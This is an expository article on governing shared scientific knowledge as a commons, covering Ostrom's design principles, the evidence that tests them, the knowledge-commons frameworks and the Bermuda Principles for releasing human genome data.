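# Governing shared scientific and technical knowledge as a commons

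## What a knowledge commons is and how one is analysed

A knowledge commons is an arrangement by which a community shares knowledge, maintains it and sets the rules for adding to it and using it. The knowledge may be scientific data, software, an encyclopaedia, a catalogue or a set of tests. Examples include Wikipedia, open-source software projects, pools in which firms license their patents to one another, wire services that let newspapers print each other's reports, and research consortia on rare diseases. Members usually contribute something, such as data, code, labour or money, and accept limits on what they may take or do.

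Scholars began to describe knowledge as a commons around 1995. People who used and studied the early web saw congestion and free riding (benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to it), and recognised them as problems long familiar from fisheries and pastures. Much of the analysis builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for studying how farmers, herders and fishers govern the water, grass and fish they share. Her results need some adapting before they apply to knowledge, because a theorem, unlike those resources, cannot be used up.

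Writers differ on what the word "commons" means. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) applies it to a resource that a group shares. *The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) applies it to an arrangement made up of a community, a resource and the rules that join them. The second usage is clearer, because the same dataset can be governed by a community's rules, kept behind a company's paywall or left on a server that nobody looks after, and it is a commons only in the first case. A commons can still be wasteful, unfair or short-lived.

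### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a provider can keep people away from it at reasonable cost. Paul Samuelson's 1954 classification had only two categories, private goods and public goods. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom gave rivalry the same weight as exclusion, which produced four categories. The examples below are mostly from Hess and Ostrom.

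| | Hard to exclude users | Easy to exclude users |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Common-pool resources: fisheries, irrigation systems, libraries | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |
| Non-rival | Public goods: sunsets, useful knowledge | Club goods (also "toll goods"): journal subscriptions, day-care centres |

Both properties come in degrees. A day-care centre is non-rival only until it fills up.

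Knowledge can be different types of good, depending on its form. Einstein's theory of relativity is a public good, since one physicist's use of it takes nothing from another's. A printed book about relativity is a private good. The library that lends the book is closer to a common-pool resource, because its desks, opening hours and staff are limited. Technology can also change a good's type. Hess and Ostrom write that digital means of "capturing" knowledge turn it from a public good into a common-pool resource. Under their own table, however, the change seems narrower. A password makes a text excludable, and therefore a club good, but leaves it as copyable as before.

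The type of a good does not determine who owns it. A forest is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a village or nobody. "The Tragedy of the Commons", the most famous argument about commons, confused the type of resource with its ownership.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture "a pasture open to all". A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does every other herdsman, until the grass is gone. If, for illustration, there are ten herdsmen and an extra animal does 2 units of damage, its owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, while the group as a whole is 1 unit worse off.

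Hardin wrote mainly about population growth, but he also applied his reasoning to fish, national parks and pollution. He proposed private property for resources that can be fenced, and laws or taxes for those that cannot. He summed up his remedy for population growth as "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon".

Hardin's arithmetic holds for the pasture he described, but that pasture was open access, meaning that anyone could use it and no community set rules for it. Hess and Ostrom count this as the first of four mistakes. Hardin also assumed that the herdsmen hardly talk to each other, that they act only on immediate self-interest, and that privatisation and government are the only solutions. He later used the example of a dark patch of 390 square miles in North Africa, seen in satellite photographs from 1974. It was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass, where the owners grazed one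 fifth of the land each year and rested the remainder. The land outside was bare, and Hardin himself reported that nobody owned it and that it was open to nomads and their herds. He had compared private property with no property, and again left out a community that owns land together and limits its own grazing.

Such communities exist. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) gathered field studies of Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese mountain forests, Spanish irrigation districts and Philippine irrigation societies. The youngest were several generations old, and the oldest dated from the Middle Ages or earlier. Margaret McKean, whose research on Japan Ostrom used, estimated that villages there once managed about 12 million hectares in common, and had found no example of such a commons suffering ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted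 where others had failed, and she did not conclude that communities always succeed. She also warned that excluding outsiders is not enough, since a closed group can ruin a pasture too.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

The specific rules differed too much from place to place to explain why these institutions lasted. Swiss villagers inherited grazing rights as individual citizens, Japanese villages gave rights only to households, and in Valencia the right to water went with the land. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features, which she called design principles. She found seven in all the long-lived cases and an eighth in the larger ones.

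1. Clearly defined boundaries. Everyone knows who may take from the resource and where the resource ends. In the Swiss village of Törbel, residents signed articles on 1 February 1483 under which an outsider who bought land there gained no right in the communal pasture, forest or waste land. The existing rights-holders alone could admit a new member.

2. Congruence between the rules and local conditions. Limits on taking suit the place, and they match what members must put in as labour, materials or money. A Törbel regulation of 1517 let no citizen send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The village could check this by counting cows as they went up the mountain, and the upkeep each owner owed generally rose with the size of his herd.

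3. Collective-choice arrangements. Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them. On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery and drew up regulations on who had rights to the water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals and what fines to levy.

4. Monitoring. Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users. Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, take turns at the fishing sites. A cheat is therefore in plain view of the person with most reason to object, the fisher whose turn it is.

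5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties begin low and rise with the gravity of the offence and the offender's record. Japanese villages employed "detectives" who patrolled the closed forest on horseback. For an occasional infraction a detective might just demand some cash and sake. Rule-breakers also forfeited what they had cut and had to pay the village to get back their tools and horses, and in the worst cases the village ostracised or banished them.

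6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The elected heads of seven canals hear each case without lawyers and decide at once, and the head of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise. Governments leave the users' right to make their own institutions unchallenged. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies, known as *zanjeras*, had formed a federation. When the national Water Code of 1976 restricted water rights to individuals and legal persons, the federation was able to incorporate, which it did in 1978. Farmers in Alicante, in Spain, fared worse for a time: the crown took over their dam in 1739, and after they regained it in 1840 they waited another 25 years for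 the right to choose their own officers.

8. Nested enterprises. In a larger system, small units run their own affairs inside bigger ones. Each of the nine *zanjeras* handles its own money and internal business. A board made up of their heads decides when to rebuild the shared dam, which the river destroys every rainy season, and teams of five to ten members look after the smaller canals.

The fourth and fifth principles surprised theorists most. Punishing a cheat burdens the punisher, while the benefit spreads over everybody, so one would expect people to shirk that job like any other contribution. Part of Ostrom's explanation is that good rules make checking almost effortless. A Valencian farmer waiting for his water has to stand near the canal anyway, and he watches the neighbour using it before him. Some people were also rewarded for checking. The Japanese detectives kept the sake, and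 the official who enforced Törbel's rule on cows kept half of every fine.

She also explained why small penalties were enough, using what the political scientist Margaret Levi called "quasi-voluntary compliance". People willingly keep a rule as long as they can see that others keep it too, and enforcement gives them that assurance. The surviving books of fines from Castellón, whose irrigation system resembled Valencia's, fit this account. In 1443, guards and farmers brought 441 fines among roughly 1,000 irrigating households, and the fines were seldom more than a few pennies. Two thirds of the people fined in a given year do not appear in the book again. Ostrom compared about 200 recorded water thefts in a year with some 25,000 opportunities for theft, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times that rate would be low.

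Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and would not say that any principle was necessary for success. Hess and Ostrom later reported that most of the robust institutions had the eight features and that failed ones lacked them. They offered the list as a starting point for investigation, not a prescription. Other scholars have since tested the list on further cases.

### How knowledge differs from a pasture

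Unlike a pasture, knowledge has to be made before it can be shared, so a community that governs it faces a different problem. Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2018) argue in *Knowledge Commons* that the usual dangers are underproduction and poor coordination, rather than the overuse Hardin described. People may not make something if others can use it without paying. A result may also be useful only if several people contribute to it, at once or one after another. The textbook remedy is a patent or copyright, which lets the maker charge. Madison and colleagues respond that universities have produced and passed on knowledge for centuries while their researchers held few such rights.

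The boundaries differ as well. A lake has a physical boundary, while a dataset's boundary depends on licences, patent claims, passwords and habits of secrecy, some controlled by members and others by legislators. Members must also decide how open to be. The Valencian irrigators hardly faced this question, because every extra farmer meant less water for the rest. An extra reader of a database takes nothing from the others, and Strandburg and colleagues point out that sharing well beyond the group that did the work often has social value. However, sharing widely can weaken the reason to join and contribute.

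Shared knowledge takes work to maintain, even when copies are free. People have to correct entries, run servers, review contributions and raise money, and an hour a curator spends on one dataset can't be spent on another. Hess and Ostrom separate three layers: ideas, the artefacts that express them (articles, databases, files) and the facilities that store the artefacts and make them available. Ideas are always non-rival and digital artefacts mostly are, while facilities have limited capacity and need upkeep. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the same distinction when he classifies AI resources as commons. Copying a training corpus does not diminish it, but documenting it, hosting it and defending its licence all take effort. Ostrom's lessons about labour and fees apply most directly to the rival resources, labour and facilities, and how far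 they apply beyond these is disputed. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy with older commons but insists that the difference is fundamental, and Hess and Ostrom left open whether findings from small, homogeneous groups apply to something so large.

Non-rival knowledge can still disappear. When publishers sold printed journals, many libraries held copies, so losing one copy did little harm. A library that rents access to a publisher's server has no copy of its own if the publisher withdraws the journal.

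Finally, the community and the resource form together. The mountain at Törbel was there before the families, who lived side by side before they wrote their rules. Members of a software project often have only the software in common. They come together to make it, and who joins determines what it becomes. Strandburg and colleagues conclude that one cannot cleanly separate the traits of such a resource from those of its makers or from their rules, and they advise researchers to take seriously the stories members tell about how the project began.

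### From Ostrom's framework to one for knowledge

Ostrom and her colleagues derived the eight principles by comparing cases. To do so, they used the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, a general list of what to examine in any setting where people deal with each other repeatedly under rules. The framework makes no predictions of its own, but it lets different researchers collect comparable facts, even when one studies a forest and another a fishery.

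The scheme has three sets of background conditions: the physical and technical nature of the resource, the traits of the community, and the rules-in-use, meaning the rules that members know and enforce rather than those in the statutes. These conditions shape an action arena, where particular people make choices with the information and powers they have. Their choices produce patterns of interaction, which lead to outcomes that an analyst judges by stated criteria such as fairness, efficiency and durability. Outcomes then feed back, as when a bad season leads members to change a rule.

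The rules of a commons operate at three levels, which Hess and Ostrom illustrate with a university's digital repository, an online archive of its researchers' papers. Operational rules cover who may deposit what, and how. Collective-choice rules determine who makes the operational rules, which in a library is mostly the administration. Constitutional rules, such as the university's charter, determine who takes part in collective choices. People can move between levels without noticing, as when a technician asks "why don't we do it differently next time?" and may thereby be proposing a new rule.

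Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg extended this scheme into the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework. Madison and colleagues dropped the starting assumption that the resource is rival and can run out. They also stopped assuming that members are self-interested choosers, which left room for generosity and historical accident. Strandburg and colleagues redrew the diagram accordingly. It now links resource, community and rules to one another from the outset, and an arrow runs from the action arena directly back to the resource, because members create the resource by interacting. Interactions and outcomes share one box because a working collaboration can be as much the purpose of a commons as anything it produces.

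Researchers use the framework as a list of questions for interviews and archival research. The right-hand column below gives the answers for the university repository, taken from Hess and Ostrom's account.

| Group of questions | What the researcher asks | University repository |
|---|---|---|
| Background environment | What legal and cultural setting surrounds the commons? Is such knowledge by default copyrighted, patented or open? | Papers are under copyright; authors can keep it and still give free access |
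| Resources | What do members pool, and how do they get it? Is it rival? What skills and infrastructure does it need? | Papers, which anyone can copy; software, servers and staff time, which are limited |
| Community members | Who belongs, in what roles? How open is the commons to each role and to the public? | Researchers who deposit, librarians and technicians who run it, readers anywhere |
| Goals and objectives | What do members want, what stands in the way, and what history do they tell? | More readers and citations; the obstacle is that authors do not deposit |
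| Governance | Who decides, and who chose them? What are the rules on membership, contribution and use? How do members handle disputes and breaches? Which norms and laws apply? | Library and faculty bodies set policy; some universities require deposit, others only urge it |
| Patterns and outcomes | Who benefits, and how? What are the costs and risks? | Free access for outsiders; collections that may stay thin |

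The last entry is based on a real case at the University of Kansas, the first American university to sign an international register of policies for depositing research openly. Its provost was enthusiastic, but deposit was voluntary, and a year later the repository held only about 650 records. The problem was too few contributions, not overuse. Although a free online copy tends to bring an author more citations, depositing takes time, and a researcher who never deposits can still read everything that others have put in.

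### A worked example: five laboratories and a shared test

A calculation shows how such a shortage arises and what could fix it. Suppose five laboratories would all benefit from a shared test, and each can pay either 1 unit or nothing towards building it. Each unit paid brings an improvement worth 0.4 units to every laboratory, whether or not it paid, because the test is non-rival and open.

One contribution is thus worth 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 to the group and costs the contributing laboratory 1. That laboratory gets back only 0.4, so it loses 0.6. The loss is the same however many others contribute, so a laboratory that considers only its own payoff never contributes. If *k* laboratories contribute, each contributor ends up with 0.4*k* − 1 and each of the others with 0.4*k*.

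| Laboratories that pay | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer | Net gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5 |

All five laboratories would be better off in the bottom row, but if each acts in its own interest, they end up in the top one. Each laboratory bears the whole cost and shares the gain with the others. This is the reverse of Hardin's pasture, where a herdsman keeps the whole gain and the damage is shared.

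The laboratories could also agree to fine any member that does not pay. Shirking saves 0.6, so a fine above 0.6 removes the gain if every shirker is caught. If an audit catches only half of them, a shirker pays half the fine on average, and the fine must exceed 1.2. In general, the fine must exceed 0.6 divided by the chance of being caught. Better monitoring therefore allows lower fines, which fits what Ostrom saw in Castellón, where there were many guards and fines were very low.

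The audit also costs money, and paying for it is a contribution like any other. Each laboratory gains 1.0 when the number of payers rises from none to five. Any one of them would therefore be better off funding an audit that cost less than 1.0 than having no test at all, but each would prefer that another laboratory fund it.

A subgroup could also go ahead without the rest. Two contributors would lose 0.2 each, so the smallest group that works is three, where each member pays 1 and receives 1.2. The two laboratories outside receive the same 1.2 without paying and have no reason to join, since a fourth payer's net gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The three members are tempted to leave for the same reason. If one stops paying while the others continue, its net gain rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But the remaining two would then lose 0.2 each, which gives them reason to stop too, and if they do, the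 member who left gets 0. An agreement that each pays only if all three pay can therefore hold without any fine, provided each member knows what the others did. The agreement gets weaker as the group grows. If one of four payers leaves, the remaining three still gain by continuing, so a threat to stop is hard to believe.

The three could instead restrict the test to those who pay. An outside laboratory would then get 0 by staying out and net 0.6 by joining as the fourth payer, so it would join. Exclusion, like the fine, gives laboratories a reason to pay, but it has a drawback that irrigation communities do not face in the same way. While the two laboratories stay out, because they are short of money or distrust the others, each misses a benefit of 1.2, or 2.4 in all, even though serving them would have cost the members nothing.

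## Evidence for Ostrom's principles, and whether they carry over to knowledge

Ostrom derived her principles from other people's fieldwork. In the 1980s she and her colleagues at Indiana University built a database of case studies on fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and other shared resources. For each case, they recorded the condition of the resource, the history of its users and the rules those users followed.

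Ostrom wrote the list to fit those cases, so they can't be used to test it. She had a theory of why it should hold elsewhere, which *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) traces to uncertainty about other people's behaviour. People avoid overusing a resource if they trust others to do the same, and rules like Ostrom's make others' behaviour easier to predict. Testing whether the list holds elsewhere requires communities she did not use to write it, including both failures and successes.

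### Seventy-seven communities

Cox and colleagues gathered 91 studies, published after Ostrom's book, that assessed her principles with or without naming them. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and when they disagreed, the study got the lower score. The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies, syntheses and statistical studies averaged between 3.5 and 4.0, while nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.3. Most of the opposition therefore came from objections to the idea of such a list rather than from fieldwork.

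The more informative part of the review covers 77 individual cases. For each, Cox and colleagues recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle was present. They split three principles in two because a community can satisfy one half without the other, which made eleven features in all. The counts below come from their data, and the totals differ between rows because many case studies did not cover every feature.

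| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can take part in changing rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4A. Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
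| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap, local conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

All eleven features were associated with success. The chance of seeing a link this strong if the feature and the outcome were unrelated was below 5 per cent for ten of them and 6.5 per cent for nested organisation. Some of these results are based on very few cases. For instance, only five communities had rules that did not fit local conditions.

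Accountable monitors had the clearest association with success. Cox and colleagues illustrate this with Gautam and Shivakoti's comparison of two forests in Nepal. In one, the villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers did not oversee them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. Enforcement also differed among the three forest communities that Ghate and Nagendra studied in the Indian state of Maharashtra. All three had graduated sanctions in their formal rules, but only the successful one strictly applied them.

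In their final list, Cox and colleagues divided monitoring differently, into checks on the users and checks on the state of the resource. Their examples of checks on the resource include a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. The final list leaves principles 3 and 5 to 8 as Ostrom wrote them.

### Which combinations go with success

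The table treats each feature separately, but real communities have several at once. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examines 69 of the same cases, all from irrigation, fishing or forestry, to see which combinations mattered. It uses a stricter standard, counting a case as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the sources reported no problems of conflict or trust among users. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and the others had 4.3.

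| | Irrigation | Fishing | Forestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with fewer than 6 features | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Success rate with more than 9 features | 86% | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues also write that cases with ten or eleven features always succeeded, which the bottom row contradicts.

They used qualitative comparative analysis to find the combinations. The method records each case as a list of features that are present or absent, then uses Boolean algebra to find the smallest combinations that go with an outcome. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among those cases, four combinations led to success, each with nine or ten of the eleven features. Four features appeared in most of these combinations: clear resource boundaries, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and conflict resolution.

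Eleven yes-or-no features allow 2,048 combinations, so 27 cases are too few to reveal much about any one of them. Baggio and colleagues checked their result by adding the other 42 cases twice, counting every feature with missing data first as absent and then as present. The sets changed, and they warn against reading any set as a general recipe. In all three activities, though, successful communities usually had both rules that fitted local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, while failed ones rarely had both.

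The importance of other features depended on the resource. User boundaries mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and accountable monitors mattered more in irrigation and forestry. The fishing results are the least certain, because 13 of the 20 case studies had no information on whom the monitors answered to.

### Why the field evidence leaves room for doubt

Ostrom drew her list from institutions that had lasted, which risks survivorship bias, since institutions that collapsed might have had the same features. In the same book, she checked for this by examining failed and fragile institutions, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, and found that they met fewer of the principles. The later reviews cover many more failures, including 30 of the 63 cases that Cox and colleagues could use to assess boundaries around users. Another form of selection remains, because researchers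 choose which communities to write about, and nobody knows how the others fared. Baggio and colleagues also reused cases from the earlier review, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

Coding is another weakness. The people who judged whether a principle was present relied on written accounts whose authors already knew the outcome. An author who has watched a fishery collapse may look harder for missing rules. Cox and colleagues had two people score each study, but not every case, and when Baggio and colleagues compared their coding with the earlier coding, they found enough discrepancies to call for better guidelines. Cox and colleagues also worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for feedback. However, 31 of their 91 studies never mentioned the principles, and these were no less supportive than the rest.

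The most serious problem is that a correlation does not show what caused what. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in India's Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages hired a guard for more months of the year. But Agrawal and Chhatre analysed 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards because a forest is already in trouble. Other principles could equally be a result of success, since a prosperous community can afford a court and regular meetings.

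Changes that outsiders impose are stronger evidence, because the community did not choose them in response to its own success or failure. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes what happened after many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. The limits villagers had set on each other lost their legal standing, and the governments had too little money and staff to enforce new ones, so the resources became open to anyone in practice. Researchers documented the damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa. This supports the seventh principle, the right to organise, though other changes in those decades may also have contributed to the damage.

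### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In an experiment the researcher sets the rules, so there is much less doubt about what caused the result. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people can keep promises to each other when no outside authority enforces them. They compared groups whose members could talk, could fine each other, or talked once and could then fine each other.

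In this series of experiments, each participant received 10 or 25 tokens per round and divided them between a shared resource and a safe alternative that paid 5 cents a token. The shared resource paid well at first, but its yield fell as the group put more into it. With 25 tokens each, people could do far more damage. Standard game theory predicts overuse under every condition. It also predicts that unenforceable promises will change nothing and that no one will pay to fine a cheat.

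Ostrom's 1998 paper gives the share of the maximum possible return that groups reached:

| Condition | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines without talk | – | 39%, with the gain lost once fees and fines are subtracted |
| One discussion, then fines | – | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Groups that agreed on a strategy and their own fines | – | 93% |
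| Groups that had this option but made no agreement | – | 56% |

Talking had a large effect even though participants made their decisions privately at their terminals and learned only the group's total afterwards. With 10 tokens, they broke their agreement on 19 of 368 occasions. When the total was too high, the group scolded the culprit without knowing who it was. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to get the culprit to keep to the agreement again.

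Fines alone achieved little. People paid to punish others far more often than theory predicts, and they mostly punished those who had overused the resource. But some who had been fined retaliated against members who had used little of it, suspecting them of imposing the fines, and the cost of punishment used up what the group had gained. In 2010 researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom, published another experiment, in which participants had avatars in a computerised landscape of resource tokens. A news report on it was headlined *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

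The 93 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the groups chose whether to adopt an agreement. Of the six groups of experienced participants given the chance to hold a "constitutional convention", four adopted one. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between them and the other two does not measure the effect of making one's own rules. The comparison between groups that could talk and groups that could not is more reliable, because the experimenters decided who could talk.

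These results support Ostrom's principles of collective choice, monitoring and modest sanctions, but they do not test those on boundaries, nesting or the right to organise. The participants also talked face to face, which members of a worldwide software project may never do.

The field evidence is also limited in scale. Cox and colleagues reviewed only communities that manage a local resource, and they are unsure whether the principles hold at larger scales. They think it plausible that proportionality, conflict resolution, nesting and a say in the rules would still matter. Outside connections can weaken even a local commons. Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in southern India and found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were closer, perhaps because farmers with other income depend less on the canal. Researchers who share a dataset usually have other work and other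 data, and most can leave more easily than a farmer can.

### Roads, software and the objection from openness

In 2026 Garrido-Merchán restated all eight principles in a paper on governing AI as a commons. Whether they apply there depends on how closely a body of knowledge resembles a canal or a forest.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the communities Ostrom studied are only one type of commons. In *Between Spanish Huertas and the Open Road*, Benkler (2013) contrasts them with highways, streets and sidewalks, which almost every market economy keeps open to all. In a *huerta*, an irrigated farming district like Valencia's, a definite set of members shares the water, while anybody may use a road under the same rules as everyone else. He also counts scientific data and the internet, from its core standards to the software on most of its servers, as open commons. In *Open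 Access and Information Commons*, Benkler (2020) adds navigable waterways, public squares and knowledge in the public domain. When an open resource becomes congested, people queue for it instead of bidding for it.

On a stricter definition, some of these are cases of open access, since no community of users governs them. They still differ from Hardin's pasture. According to Michel Bauwens's reading notes in the P2P Foundation's *Political Economy of the Commons*, Benkler separates who may enter from whether rules apply. Sidewalks and the air people breathe are both open, but only sidewalks are regulated.

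If Benkler is right, two of the features with the best support in the field matter much less for shared knowledge. In the data of Cox and colleagues, only 2 of 24 communities without clear boundaries around users succeeded, and only 1 of 10 in which benefits were out of proportion to contributions. Yet free software has spread to most of the world's servers even though anyone can use it without contributing. This is possible because software is non-rival, so an extra user places almost no burden on its developers.

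The principles could still apply to the smaller group that writes and reviews the code. Its members' time is rival, and they have to decide who may join and how to deal with rule-breakers. On this view, a knowledge commons has a loose boundary around its users and a tighter one around its contributors. Benkler's contrast is therefore a good reason to drop the first principle for readers and users, but not for the people who maintain the resource. Similarly, on a small scale, herders in the Sahel share overlapping pasture zones and negotiate access case by case. The critics who cite such examples against fixed boundaries do not want open access either.

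According to the summary of his chapter in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg, 2014), Daniel Cole thinks Ostrom's concepts and methods can help scholars compare institutions, diagnose their problems and even predict results. But he writes that anyone who wants her work to show what intellectual property law should look like is "bound to be disappointed (or dishonest)". One reason is that Ostrom taught that there are no panaceas. The other is that knowledge has no agreed measure of success. Most people accept that a fishery should last, but how long a knowledge commons lasts doesn't show whether it has succeeded, since an archive can last for decades unread and a research consortium can disband after finding a treatment.

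The contrast is probably less sharp than Cole suggests. *Defining Success in the Commons* (Barnett and colleagues, 2020) points out that scholars have no single definition of success for natural resources either. People in the same case may disagree about whether it succeeded, and a gain for the resource may harm some of its users. The two reviews of Ostrom's principles also used different definitions. Cole's warning still matters in practice, because people have to say what a database or a set of tests is for before they can say that a principle "works" for it.

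### Questions before principles

Frischmann and colleagues share the enthusiasm for knowledge commons but worry that it may rest on anecdote, ideology and wishful thinking, which they also see in debates over patents and copyright. They therefore adopt Ostrom's method but not her list of principles. They apply the questions of the GKC framework to many cases and put off drawing general principles until they have enough answers to compare. This approach suits a new subject because a researcher who visits a data-sharing project to check for graduated sanctions may overlook that the project's real problem is incompatible file formats.

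The 77 cases could have shown Ostrom's principles to be wrong, but no case can count against a list of questions, because it makes no predictions. Such a list also gives little help to someone who has to set up a commons now.

By 2017, GKC researchers had produced 26 case studies. The eleven in the 2014 book covered subjects ranging from genome research and a citizen-science project on galaxies to roller derby and the United States Congress, and the other fifteen dealt with medicine. In *Governing Knowledge Commons: An Appraisal*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison describe what recurred across these cases.

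Communities often faced bigger obstacles than free riding. Consortia on rare diseases have to cooperate because no single hospital sees enough patients. Specialists from different fields bring different habits and may disagree about how to define the disease. Data from many sources need common formats. Communities also had to divide rival resources, such as time, money, tissue samples and credit for publications. Members joined for varied reasons, often with both cooperative and competitive motives.

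Some of the findings do not fit Ostrom's principles well. Nested organisation appeared in a few of the medical cases, but more often a commons overlapped with hospitals, universities and companies that shared its members and some of its tasks, and none had authority over the others. Ostrom's seventh principle is that the state should not interfere, but in the medical cases the state often paid for the research or the shared infrastructure, as well as regulating it. Strandburg and colleagues do not treat this involvement as purely beneficial, and they cite cases in which uniform rules from above held back patients and doctors.

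The second set of cases also changed the GKC authors' conclusion from the 2014 book that informal governance under a trusted leader was often critical. In several medical cases, leadership mattered little because existing norms of sharing, formal rules or a founder who supplied the infrastructure served the same purpose. The 2014 book also suggested that a commons changes its rules as it grows, but none of the medical cases had a long enough history to confirm this.

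Strandburg and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions or offer strong policy advice because they consider knowledge commons too diverse for the evidence so far. They say only that the recurring themes make the framework a reasonable basis for forming and testing hypotheses. That caution seems right, since adding just fifteen cases changed the finding on leadership. The 26 studies are detailed, but Strandburg and colleagues do not score them for success and failure against each of the eight principles, the way Cox and colleagues did for forests and fisheries. Large-sample studies of open-source software and wikis come closer to such a test.

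## Human genome data: rules for release before publication

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort, from 1990 to 2003, to read the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA. It involved laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China. The sequence went into public databases, where anyone could copy it at almost no cost, but it was expensive to produce. The original plan called for about $200 million a year for 15 years. Two funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, which gave them great power over the terms on which everyone else took part.

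Human geneticists did not customarily share data early. Finding the gene behind a disease could take ten years, and rival teams often kept data from each other even after publishing. American funders at first let researchers wait 12 to 18 months before releasing data, according to WashU's *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields* (2010). In 1992 the NIH and the Department of Energy set a limit of six months. The limit was meant to give researchers time to check their data and gain "some scientific advantage from the effort they have invested" (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018).

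### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met at a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. John Sulston, of the Sanger Centre in England, and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St Louis, proposed a much shorter deadline. They had sequenced much of the genome of a nematode worm together, and sharing data early had helped their laboratories catch errors and avoid doing the same work twice. Sulston wrote the proposal on a whiteboard:

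- Large sequencing centres would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters on their own websites, preferably daily.
- They would send finished, annotated sequence to the public databases immediately.
- All human sequence from these centres would be in the public domain, free for both research and commercial development.

They thought 1,000 letters was the shortest stretch likely to be accurate. The 1997 meeting raised the threshold to 2,000 and defined "finished" sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 letters. In 1998 the project extended the rules to the other species it was sequencing, such as the mouse and the fruit fly.

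Daily release had several purposes. With 99 per cent of the human genome still to be sequenced, laboratories needed to know what others were doing. Daily release also stopped the large centres from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it. It was also meant to prevent patents on gene fragments of unknown function, which several companies were seeking. An invention must be new to be patented, and a sequence already on a public website is not new. The NIH could not simply forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives American grant-holders the first right to patent what they invent with public money. Instead, it made rapid release a condition of its sequencing grants, called raw sequence inappropriate for patenting and said it would monitor grant-holders' patent filings.

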